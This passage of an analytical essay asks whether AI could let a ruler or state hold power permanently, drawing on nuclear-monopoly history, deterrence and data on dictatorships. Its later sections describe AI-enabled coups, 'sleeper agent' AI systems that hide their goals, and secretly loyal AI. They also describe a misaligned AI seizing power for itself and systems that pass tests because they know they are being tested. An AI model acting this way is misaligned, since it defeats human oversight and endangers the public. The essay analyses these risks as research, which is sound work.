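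One risk to permanent rule is that the ruler may choose to give it up. Suppose nobody can remove a dictator who no longer ages, but each year he has a 0.1% chance of deciding to step down. There is then about an even chance that he does so within 690 years. His advisers and the lack of criticism might lower the yearly chance, but it would have to keep falling for his rule to last forever.

MacAskill thinks future technology might let people choose precisely what to believe and want. A religious zealot could give himself unshakeable certainty in his faith, and a dictator could remove any future wish to retire. The dictator's desire to rule could then no longer change, at least if he never altered himself again.

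Eubanks explains why making control permanent may be difficult. A single system that cannot rely on independent copies has to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings, and over a long enough time it will probably have to modify itself. It might then drop the rule that made it try to survive. To rule this out, it would have to check every later change each modification could lead to, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no single procedure can do this for all possible programs.

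Eubanks then treats the resulting risk as an unknown "complexity tax" on the odds of survival, using a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined as the chance that a randomly chosen program halts. This step is doubtful because a ruler would not choose his programs at random, and Eubanks acknowledges that engineers can often prove how a particular program will behave. A ruler might therefore fall back on the less capable but more stable AI that Finnveden and colleagues consider, but he would have to hold back everyone else's AI for as long as he ruled.

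## The view that an AI lead would be temporary, and evidence on how long leads last

A ruler who wants to hold back everyone else's AI first needs a substantial lead. Many writers doubt that anyone would get one, or keep it long enough to matter. Some expect rivals to stay close behind and catch up. Others think one country might pull far ahead but would still have to bargain with any opponent that had nuclear weapons. On either view, a decisive strategic advantage would be rare, and a leader could lose it before starting to make their rule permanent.

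### How far behind a rival has to be

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a narrow lead would be decisive. In its example, which numbers successive levels of capability, AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29. If so, coming second by a single level would be much less of a disaster than the race's supporters fear.

Followers also have some advantages. Extra computing power and data seem to bring smaller and smaller improvements, so a leader may need more resources for its next advance than a follower needs to reproduce the last one. A follower can also take a shortcut called distillation, training its model on the answers of the leader's model, or it can steal the leader's model. The paper cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined and well-resourced state. In 2025 the general view was that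 AI companies had reached level two or three and could not get to level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

A follower might still fail to keep up. A thief has to be able to run and improve the stolen model. Returns might also stop diminishing if AI systems kept finding better algorithms, the process that is supposed to make a lead compound. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as an open question.

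A leader that did improve quickly would also have to do so before anyone stopped it, so it needs a jump in capability that is both large and sudden. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that advantage is relative. If AI raised military power gradually, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. If they saw early that one project would be decisive, they could attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state might risk war this way if it judged that a limited attack, perhaps with malware or conventional missiles, would not escalate.

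Weapons also take time to build. *Against racing to AGI* cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who draw on the history of general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly lead to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A country with brilliant drone designs would still need factories to make millions of drones, and its rivals would have years to respond while it built them.

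### What survives a first strike

Even a leader that stayed far ahead would have to worry about nuclear retaliation. A state has a "second-strike capability" if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described to 80,000 Hours three ways an attacker could remove that capability: destroy every weapon in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the other side launched in reply.

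AI could help with all three. For example, it might combine readings from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to find submarines. But the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. They can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, hang netting over roads to hide missile trucks, or build decoy trucks.

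Disabling the launch networks might not be enough either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order retaliation if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system, Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone. The attacker also could not rehearse any part of the plan against the real targets, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested system.

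Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, gives two reasons why a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. The surviving 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage to the United States, and the United States did not conquer the world when it alone had the bomb.

If the target has 300 warheads, a strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 15. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would have to reduce its chance of missing any particular warhead to about one in 30,000, if the misses were independent. In practice they would not be. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single undetected submarine could leave most of the arsenal intact.

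Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe a long-running disagreement over how much a state gains from being able to destroy most of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academics hold that any substantial retaliation is unacceptable, so destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little. The "damage limitation" approach, which the US government has long followed, treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If that is right, being able to destroy 95% of an arsenal, leaving fifteen warheads out of three hundred, would make the leading state's threats more credible in a crisis, even if it never attacked. Better technology can't settle how much damage a government would accept, because that depends on what is at stake and who is in charge.

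Deterrence also protects only the things a state would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a country with AGI could win proxy wars even if its rivals kept all their nuclear weapons. If the United States lost the race, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. The winner would be the strongest state on Earth without "ruling the world". Its control would not extend worldwide, and it would not have a decisive strategic advantage even in the weak sense.

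Existing imbalances between countries suggest that a very lopsided balance of power can last for decades without one side dominating the other. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet Winter-Levy points out that neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the matters it cares about most. These are differences in wealth, though, and superintelligence might bring kinds of pressure that money does not.

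### How a wide gap could undermine deterrence

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast AI progress could leave one country's arsenal vulnerable for a time, if it produced military advantages faster than threatened states could adapt. Other countries might not notice when this period began if the leader only used AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already had. If the leader had to place sensors throughout the oceans, its rivals would find that easier to spot and would have longer to respond.

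Govind Pimpale's article for AI Frontiers argues that a wide enough gap could defeat deterrence anyway. He bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If only one side has AI that can do most of the design and engineering, its costs fall while the other side's stay the same.

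The leader could then afford projects that were previously too expensive. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that could detect even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one moral restraint on launching it.

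Pimpale writes in his longer piece on the subject that missile defence makes the plan viable because the attacker no longer needs a perfect strike. If each of the fifteen warheads that survived in the example above has a 90% chance of being shot down, the chance that none gets through is about 21%. At 99%, it is about 86%. The attacker can therefore miss some warheads in its first strike, but only if its missile defence is nearly perfect.

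Pimpale's cost figures support his conclusion less than they first appear to. The tenfold fall in costs that he forecasts would cut the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. In his example of a reversed ratio, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would take a hundredfold fall. Equal prices might be enough for a leader with a much larger economy, but the defender could respond with decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors.

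Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free and nothing else changed, one company's costs would fall by about half and the other's by about two thirds. To reach a tenth of current costs, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs of making and launching the rockets to between a fifth and a third of what they are now. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many components are expensive mainly for the design and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

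Building all this would also warn the defender. Pimpale says the defender could expand its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI programme, or negotiate, but he is pessimistic about each. New silos might cost the defender more than they cost the leader to defeat, sabotage works only before the leader has trained the AI that matters, and the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that helps only the other side. But his plan depends on the AI gap staying wide throughout construction. If the defender built or stole comparable AI halfway through, its costs would fall too, and the leader would lose much of its advantage.

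The argument therefore gives a leader that stays well ahead for years a plausible route to a DSA in the weak sense. That power depends on a cost advantage, so it would fade as rivals caught up, unless the leader used it to hold them back.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted a little over four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

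For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy has published official totals for each year. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher estimates. The official totals are probably more reliable, since they come from the government that owned the bombs.

| Year | DOE | NRDC |
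|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to the DOE, the United States built 179 bombs in these years, 166 of them in 1948 and 1949. In the spring of 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven, none of them fully assembled. The monopoly was least useful militarily when it was most secure, and it was about to end by the time the United States had enough bombs for a serious campaign. By Winter-Levy's figure, a single submarine today can carry 200 warheads, more than the 170 bombs the United States had in 1949.

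Conquest with these forces would have been very difficult. The air force had few aircraft that could deliver the bombs and no settled plan for using them, while the Soviet army was large and close to Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender.

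However, the stockpile was small partly because the government had decided not to fight another war. A government intent on conquest would have kept the bomb factories running at wartime speed and built enough aircraft to deliver the bombs. The figures are therefore good evidence that the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union with the forces it had, but weaker evidence that it could not have built the forces to do so within four years.

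Some people did want to use the advantage. Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, attacking an enemy before it could attack, became widespread and influenced postwar planning. But attacking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders often advocated it only in veiled terms.

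The government tried an agreement instead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed.

According to Winter-Levy, the United States held back because its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, did not want another war, and did not want to look like the aggressor. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes a contradiction in American thinking by 1949. Atomic bombs seemed suited to surprise attacks, which were at odds with the country's constitutional and military practice. But they also seemed a cheap way to keep order in the postwar world, and they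 were attractive mainly because no other country had them.

It is hard to say how much of this was restraint and how much was weakness, because a president who doubts that an attack would work never has to decide whether to launch one that would. The monopoly is therefore weaker evidence than Rodriguez suggests for how a state would behave if it could disarm its rivals. Winter-Levy complains that the term "decisive advantage" covers many different things. The four years from 1945 show why, since having the only bombs, being able to win a war with them and being willing to start one were separate matters.

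The bombs did not give the United States much political control either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, despite the American monopoly. The monopoly probably did make Soviet leaders more careful, since they seem to have feared American bombs and did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

Katzke and Futerman write that the case for racing depends on superintelligence resembling nuclear weapons, which they say brought "an immediate and dramatic shift in the balance of power". That was true for Japan in August 1945. The shift was slower between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the United States took years to turn the invention into an arsenal and the Soviet Union used those years to build its own bomb.

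The Soviet Union was already working on an atomic bomb when the American monopoly began. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all decided during the Second World War to build one. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, helped the Soviet project. The United States did not bomb the Soviet laboratories or threaten to. According to Asterisk, the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised everyone, including the people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

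The American nuclear monopoly is the best evidence available on how long an undefended advantage lasts. It lasted about as long as the Soviet Union needed to build its own bomb. It is poor evidence on what would have happened if the United States had defended its advantage by force, so a defender of permanence can argue that the Americans wasted their opportunity and that an AI-equipped leader would be less reluctant. But Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and a United States determined to stay alone would have had to stop each of them as well, including its own allies, and then keep inspecting them all. Inspectors backed by a monopoly might have been hard to refuse, but the monopoly would still have needed decades of enforcement after a war to stop the Soviet Union.

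Later American advantages also proved temporary. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable design by 1955. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that this never came close to making a splendid first strike possible, and the Soviet Union adapted, though slowly. In each case the country that was behind already had a large weapons programme, which a disarmed country would not have.

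### How long leads in AI have lasted

Evidence about AI is more recent and harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the best scores on public tests at different times since 2023. All three companies are American, though, so their competition is weak evidence of how long one state's lead over another would last.

The catch-up that drew the most attention was between countries. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming. *Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations at about that time that a competitor had distilled a leading company's model, meaning that it had trained its own model on the other's outputs. If the accusations were correct, the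 catch-up depended partly on the leader selling access to its model.

How much of an advantage a four-month lead gives depends on how fast AI is progressing. METR has published two estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI can do to double, seven months and 89 days. At the slower pace, a four-month lead means the leader's AI can do tasks about one and a half times as long, and at the faster pace about two and a half times as long. Nobody knows what ratio would be decisive. If it took a thousandfold advantage in task length, a leader would have to be almost two and a half years ahead at the faster pace and nearly six years ahead at the slower one. If a tenfold advantage were enough, a ten-month lead might do at the faster pace.

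Public scores can also misstate the gap, because outsiders can test only the models they have access to. When DeepSeek's R1 came out, it was about level with OpenAI's released models but behind o3, which OpenAI had already announced but did not release until April 2025. Neither comparison counts undisclosed models, which a follower might have as well as a leader, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that a race would make companies and governments more secretive, which would make public comparisons less informative at the time they matter most.

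Only a few American officials knew how many nuclear weapons their own country had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". If a senator who specialised in the subject could not measure his own country's lead, other governments had even less information. A government today might misjudge a rival's AI just as badly.

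These figures also call for caution because no leader in AI has yet tried to block its rivals by force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which may slow Chinese companies down, but it has not attacked their data centres or demanded that they stop. Leading companies have mostly sold access to their models, sometimes to competitors. The United States likewise did not use force to protect its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949.

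Supporters of a lasting advantage can accept all of this evidence, because a leader could still act during a four-month lead. It counts against their view only if the leader could not do enough in that time to make its advantage last. That looks likely for leads as short as those seen so far, because weapons take a long time to build and the leader would risk nuclear retaliation. The record provides little evidence either way about a lead of several years during an intelligence explosion.

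### Rivals from outside the solar system

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a power which dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would still face competition from "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand and take over the space they reach. He expects this competition in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". His objection would apply even to a leader that had disarmed everyone on Earth.

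This is a fair objection to the word "forever", since a civilisation might continue after aliens had overthrown its rulers. It matters most for people who count in trillions of years, as Finnveden and colleagues sometimes do, because a billion years is only a thousandth of a trillion.

However, a hegemon that had spent a billion years expanding and arming might survive meeting a rival, by holding its borders or making a treaty. The objection also offers no comfort to anyone living under the hegemon, since a billion years is more than three thousand times as long as the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed. The decision about whether to resist would be the same if the dictatorship lasted a billion years or forever.

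Hanson's doubts about how a ruler would reach that position matter more in practice. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* relies partly on the fact that AI systems need never die. Hanson replies that it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, and that until recently biologists considered bacteria immortal even though they compete fiercely. Companies, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change a great deal. Software can be copied without error, but it still changes and degrades in use. He thinks only a very rapid takeover by one AI would produce the kind of ruler MacAskill fears, and he has long been sceptical of such takeovers.

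He also points out that values could stop changing even if no one ruled. Decentralised competition might continue until the "fittest" values were the most common, and in a stable universe they might stay that way. If he is right, the world could end up with fixed values that no one had chosen, even if rivals caught up with every leader and nobody held a DSA for long.

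## How rulers lose power from within, and whether AI would prevent it

A hegemon that had disarmed every rival would still depend on people at home. Its generals could turn on their leader, its citizens could protest en masse, and the leader would eventually die and leave the state to someone with different ideas. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that hopes to last must first win dominance over a substantial part of the world and then entrench that dominance against competitors, resistance and social change. Past dictatorships give some idea of how hard entrenchment has been without AI.

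### How long dictatorships have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders, so a regime can outlive its leader. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua, for example, counts as one regime although several family members held power in turn.

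The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes, in which other officers can constrain the leader, and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of eight years. Monarchies lasted longest. Leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5% of ruling monarchs lost power each year, and about 2% of monarchies ended. Under military rule, 16 to 20% of leaders and about 13% of regimes fell each year. Even at the monarchies' rate, a steady 2% a year, a regime would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century.

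These figures cover autocracies in general, not only those that began with a seizure of power. Some of the 280 started as elected governments that later shut out the opposition, and some were still in power in 2010. All of them relied on human soldiers and had foreign neighbours, and none had advanced AI. The figures are therefore a reasonable starting estimate of how long a leader who took over one country tomorrow would last, but a poor one for a global hegemon.

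Dictatorship as a form of government lasts much longer than any particular dictatorship, because more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. The median unbroken stretch of undemocratic rule was 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. Iran has had autocratic government since 1925, but the clerics who took power in 1979 arrested most of the shah's officials who were still in the country.

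In Bolivia, General René Barrientos seized power in 1964. When he died in 1969, a civilian succeeded him under the constitution, but the commander of the army, Alfredo Ovando, overthrew the new president. Hugo Banzer, an exiled former officer, seized power in 1971. Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in those years. A country, or a world, could therefore be stuck with dictatorship even if each dictator held power only briefly.

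Rulers have strong reasons to hold on to power. Of the personalist leaders who lost it, 69% went into exile or prison or were killed by their opponents soon afterwards, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Leaders were also less likely to escape all three fates when their regime fell to a new autocracy (27%) than when it fell to a democracy (60%). Personalist rulers therefore have the most to fear from losing power, but their regimes are still among the shortest-lived.

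### Allies, soldiers and the public

The political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes two dangers to a dictator, the allies he has to share power with and the public he rules. The allies have been much more dangerous. By Svolik's count, insiders staging coups removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Geddes and colleagues use Svolik's records of leaders alongside another data set.

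A coup can succeed even if most of the army would prefer it to fail. Tom Davidson explained why to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so in a crisis most try to join the side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call a meeting of senior officers and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each officer has reason to think the others support the coup.

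A general who takes power this way depends on the same kind of shared expectation, and another general can change it by broadcasting from another radio station. Public discontent can also reach the ruling general through his own troops, who have families and friends outside the barracks. Davidson describes how officers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they ran the country. The officers could not govern without those people's cooperation.

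### Succession and the example of other countries

Some regimes survive coups and mass protests, then change because the next leader doesn't share the last one's convictions. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) puts such changes at the centre of his argument about whether tyranny could last. He writes about totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human beings as well as rule them. He thinks the best thing one can say about them is that the main ones did not last very long, and he asks whether that was inherent in the system or an accident.

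Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended largely by accident. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Economic failure doesn't explain the reforms that followed, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came under new leaders when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let people criticise him. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms ran out of control. In Caplan's view the Politburo could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners.

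Caplan argues that successors lost their faith mainly because they could see other countries. People in freer societies were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to travel and notice. A regime can prevent these demoralising comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from abroad and falls behind, and after some generations its neighbours become strong enough to remove it at little risk.

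A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and it could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it. Stagnation might even help, since "avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, though each extra state would raise the chance that one liberalised and made the rest look bad.

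Caplan admits that the argument rests on very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. The argument also depends on what counts as an ending. Caplan dates the end of totalitarianism in China to the years after Mao's death, but the Communist Party has governed the country since 1949, and its regime has survived by the definition that Geddes and colleagues use. China under Deng should therefore offer little comfort to someone who fears that a ruling group will never lose power, but it can offer a good deal to someone who fears that mass terror will never stop.

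World government would also deprive a ruler of foreign enemies, which help tyrants keep power. A reader of Caplan's summary at Econlib (2005) pointed out that a world despot could not use them to justify extraordinary powers. Caplan cites George Orwell's suggestion that hostile totalitarian states keep one another's fervour alive. A global ruler could still invent enemies. His officials might also compare their lives with the past, at least until everyone who remembered it had died.

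Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. Each figure combines the chance that the tyranny arises with the chance that it lasts, and Caplan doesn't separate the two. If a single world government had an even chance of becoming totalitarian, the 25% would mean that the resulting tyranny had an even chance of lasting a millennium. If it were certain to become totalitarian, the same figure would mean that the tyranny had only a one in four chance of lasting that long.

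He did not expect anyone to seize the world by force. In a footnote, he answered Bostrom's suggestion that a country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate everyone else. He thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically and feared that it would then decay.

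### What each AI remedy would fix

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview, says that past totalitarian regimes all fell to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in values, and suggests that future technology may help rulers overcome these threats. With outside forces gone, only internal threats remain, and those that have been proposed fall into roughly six groups.

| How rulers fall | Proposed remedy | Does it exist in 2026? | Must the ruler already be secure? |
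|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse orders or join a coup | Robots and weapons loyal to one person | No army has machines that can replace all its soldiers | Yes, until the machines take over from the soldiers |
| Officials and workers stop cooperating | AI staff | In part: AI does some office work, but cannot run a state | Yes, until the AI can do nearly all the work |
| Opponents organise | Surveillance | Yes | No |
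| The ruler dies | A much longer life | No | Yes, since it helps only a ruler whom nobody removes first |
| A successor loses conviction | Copies of the ruler | No | Yes, because the people he replaces hold power |
| A new generation disagrees | Citizens designed to agree | Not for people | Yes, for decades |

Loyal machines would address the most common cause of downfall. Robots that obey one person would do so whichever side seemed likely to win, so a rival general with a radio station could not persuade them to defect. Davidson's case from Ghana would also have gone differently if the officers could have replaced everyone who refused to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler could then replace even his closest allies. But they say all this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in 2025.

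Until such machines arrive, the ruler depends on the people they are meant to replace. Soldiers would probably notice what was coming, and a general who learns that robots will take over his division next year has a reason to move against the ruler this year. The ruler could try to prevent this by moving slowly and reassuring his officers, or by giving them comfortable retirements, but the period of replacement may still be the most dangerous of his career.

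An obedient army also protects whoever commands it, including a reformer. If Gorbachev had inherited millions of robots that obeyed the general secretary without question, the hard-liners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991 would have had a harder task, and he could have continued his reforms. Machines loyal to an office protect its holder whatever policies he chooses. To make his own policies permanent, the founder would have to make the machines enforce a written text instead, and then, as with the AGI-enforced constitution, he would be bound by it too.

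Surveillance is the one remedy in the table that rulers already have, and Caplan doubted that it would prolong totalitarian rule. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party, who said the right things until they were in charge. Caplan thought brain scans might one day find them, or that a regime could screen its members for genes associated with independent thinking. AI could make ordinary surveillance far more thorough by reading every message a rising official had ever sent. Somebody would still have to act on the findings, though. The men who promoted Gorbachev had plenty of informers, but on Caplan's account they failed to make holding power their top priority.

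Longer lives would postpone the succession problem indefinitely. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. But they were unusual. In one of the two data sets on leaders that Geddes and colleagues compare, rulers lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. A cure for ageing would therefore mainly help rulers who had already secured themselves against their colleagues.

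Hereditary succession is the oldest way to make a ruler's power outlast his life, and the low failure rate of monarchies suggests that it helps. Everyone knows who the next ruler will be, so there is less to fight over. But the heir may not take after the founder. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a discussion of Orwell, made this point about North Korea, adding that a ruling family offers few candidates from which to find an efficiently brutal ruler. Caplan saw some merit in this. He argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, and that conditions stay bleak until the whole founding generation has died.

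Copying the ruler is meant to remove the remaining chance that the regime fails from within. In MacAskill's Stalin example, from the Forethought essay, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is a copy of Stalin, or of an AGI trained to imitate him very closely. There is no successor who could lose faith, and no soldier refuses an order that Stalin would have given.

Finnveden and colleagues doubted that such copies would get on with one another. Stalin's history adds to the doubt, since he had many of his closest associates shot and every copy would remember doing it. A government of Stalins would also share his errors, because every member would disbelieve the same reports. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in regimes like his are afraid to pass on bad news. A global ruler need not fear invasion, but he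 could misjudge an epidemic or a failing power grid in the same way.

Stalin would also have had to get the copies into the Politburo. In the 1950s its members were powerful men with their own followers, and a proposal to replace them with copies of him would have united them against him. He could have done it only if he was already safe from them, and in that case the copies would mainly have kept his rule going through his old age and after his death.

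The last remedy is to design people who agree. MacAskill expects most beings after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and he thinks parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children too. He therefore thinks the subjects of a future dystopia would probably endorse their leader sincerely, rather than secretly hate the regime as they are usually imagined to. A dictator who was certain that they would never rebel would not need to watch them. Caplan foresaw genetic engineering and psychiatric drugs being used to similar effect, and noted that such a regime might be less violent than its predecessors.

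For human citizens this would take at least twenty or thirty years, until the first designed children were old enough to become soldiers and officials. Most personalist regimes in the postwar data did not last half that long. In the meantime the ruler has to govern the parents, who may object to what he is doing to their children. Designed AI citizens could be ready much sooner, but the plan would work only if their makers can give them the intended preferences.

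### Whether the enforcers would obey

Loyal AI soldiers, AI officials, an AI imitation of the ruler and designed AI citizens all depend on AI systems having the goals they were meant to have. If they don't, a ruler who has dismissed his human army has nobody left to defend him.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such machines would obey. Their builders would have to solve the alignment problem, and the solution would have to hold during a crisis, when rivals might be sending the machines false orders. Peacetime exercises could not fully test this, because a real coup might involve tricks that the exercises left out.

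Small failures of obedience would matter too. A dictator needs guards that do what he orders and no more, and a machine that went further could start a fight he had meant to avoid. A company can keep an unreliable AI system off the market, but a ruler whose human officers were already wavering might have to deploy one.

Someone who expects permanent rule can reply, as Finnveden and colleagues do, that a hegemon with no competitors could take its time over this problem. The reply has some force, because commercial pressure partly explains why companies rush to release imperfect models. But it applies only to a ruler who is able to wait, and while he waits he relies on human soldiers and allies, with all the risks shown in the postwar figures.

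AI systems could also be loyal to the wrong person, and this danger may be harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems secretly loyal to the head of an AI company, and they point to existing demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A ruler already in power would have to worry that his own AI systems were secretly loyal to someone else, since few dictators could check a neural network themselves. He would have to trust the engineers who told him that his army was loyal, and they would become as dangerous to him as the generals had been.

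Davidson told Filan that a plotter who secretly controlled 10% of the military's AI systems could succeed if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He was describing how someone might take power, but a plotter could remove a ruler the same way. A ruler could reduce the risk by ordering every machine to defend him at the first sign of trouble, but then the army might open fire over a false alarm.

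Machine soldiers would also fail differently from human ones. When some human soldiers refuse to shoot, a ruler can send in another regiment. If every regiment runs on the same model, a flaw that makes one disobey may make them all disobey at once. He could reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for democracies that want to prevent coups, but then he would have several groups of engineers to worry about, and their machines might be on different sides.

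The worst case for the ruler is an AI system that has hidden its own aims from everyone. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup relying on such a system might succeed only until the system seized power for itself. They add that people are less likely to use an AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned. But if plotters reject only the systems whose disloyalty shows, those they trust will include both loyal systems and the ones that best hide their disloyalty. Another test does little to tell these apart if the system knows it is being tested.

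## What is lost when gaining and keeping power are treated as one event

An order can begin with or without a seizure of dominant power, and in either case it may or may not be permanent. The table below allows all four combinations. Treating gaining power and keeping it forever as one event rules out orders that begin with a seizure but later end, and permanent orders that begin without one.

| | The order ends | The order lasts as long as civilisation |
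|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes power | A state disarms all its rivals, rules the world for forty years, and breaks up when its generals fight over the succession | A state disarms all its rivals, and its AGI enforces the same constitution ever after |
| Nobody seizes power | The United States has the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, does not conquer the world, and loses its monopoly | States with unbeatable defences keep the same borders, or AGIs enforce a treaty that nobody can break |

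Merging the two events removes the top-left and bottom-right cells. Of the four examples, only the American monopoly has happened. A temporary world dictatorship would be a larger version of many past empires, but writers who define a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as permanent have no term for it.

### Permanence without a seizure

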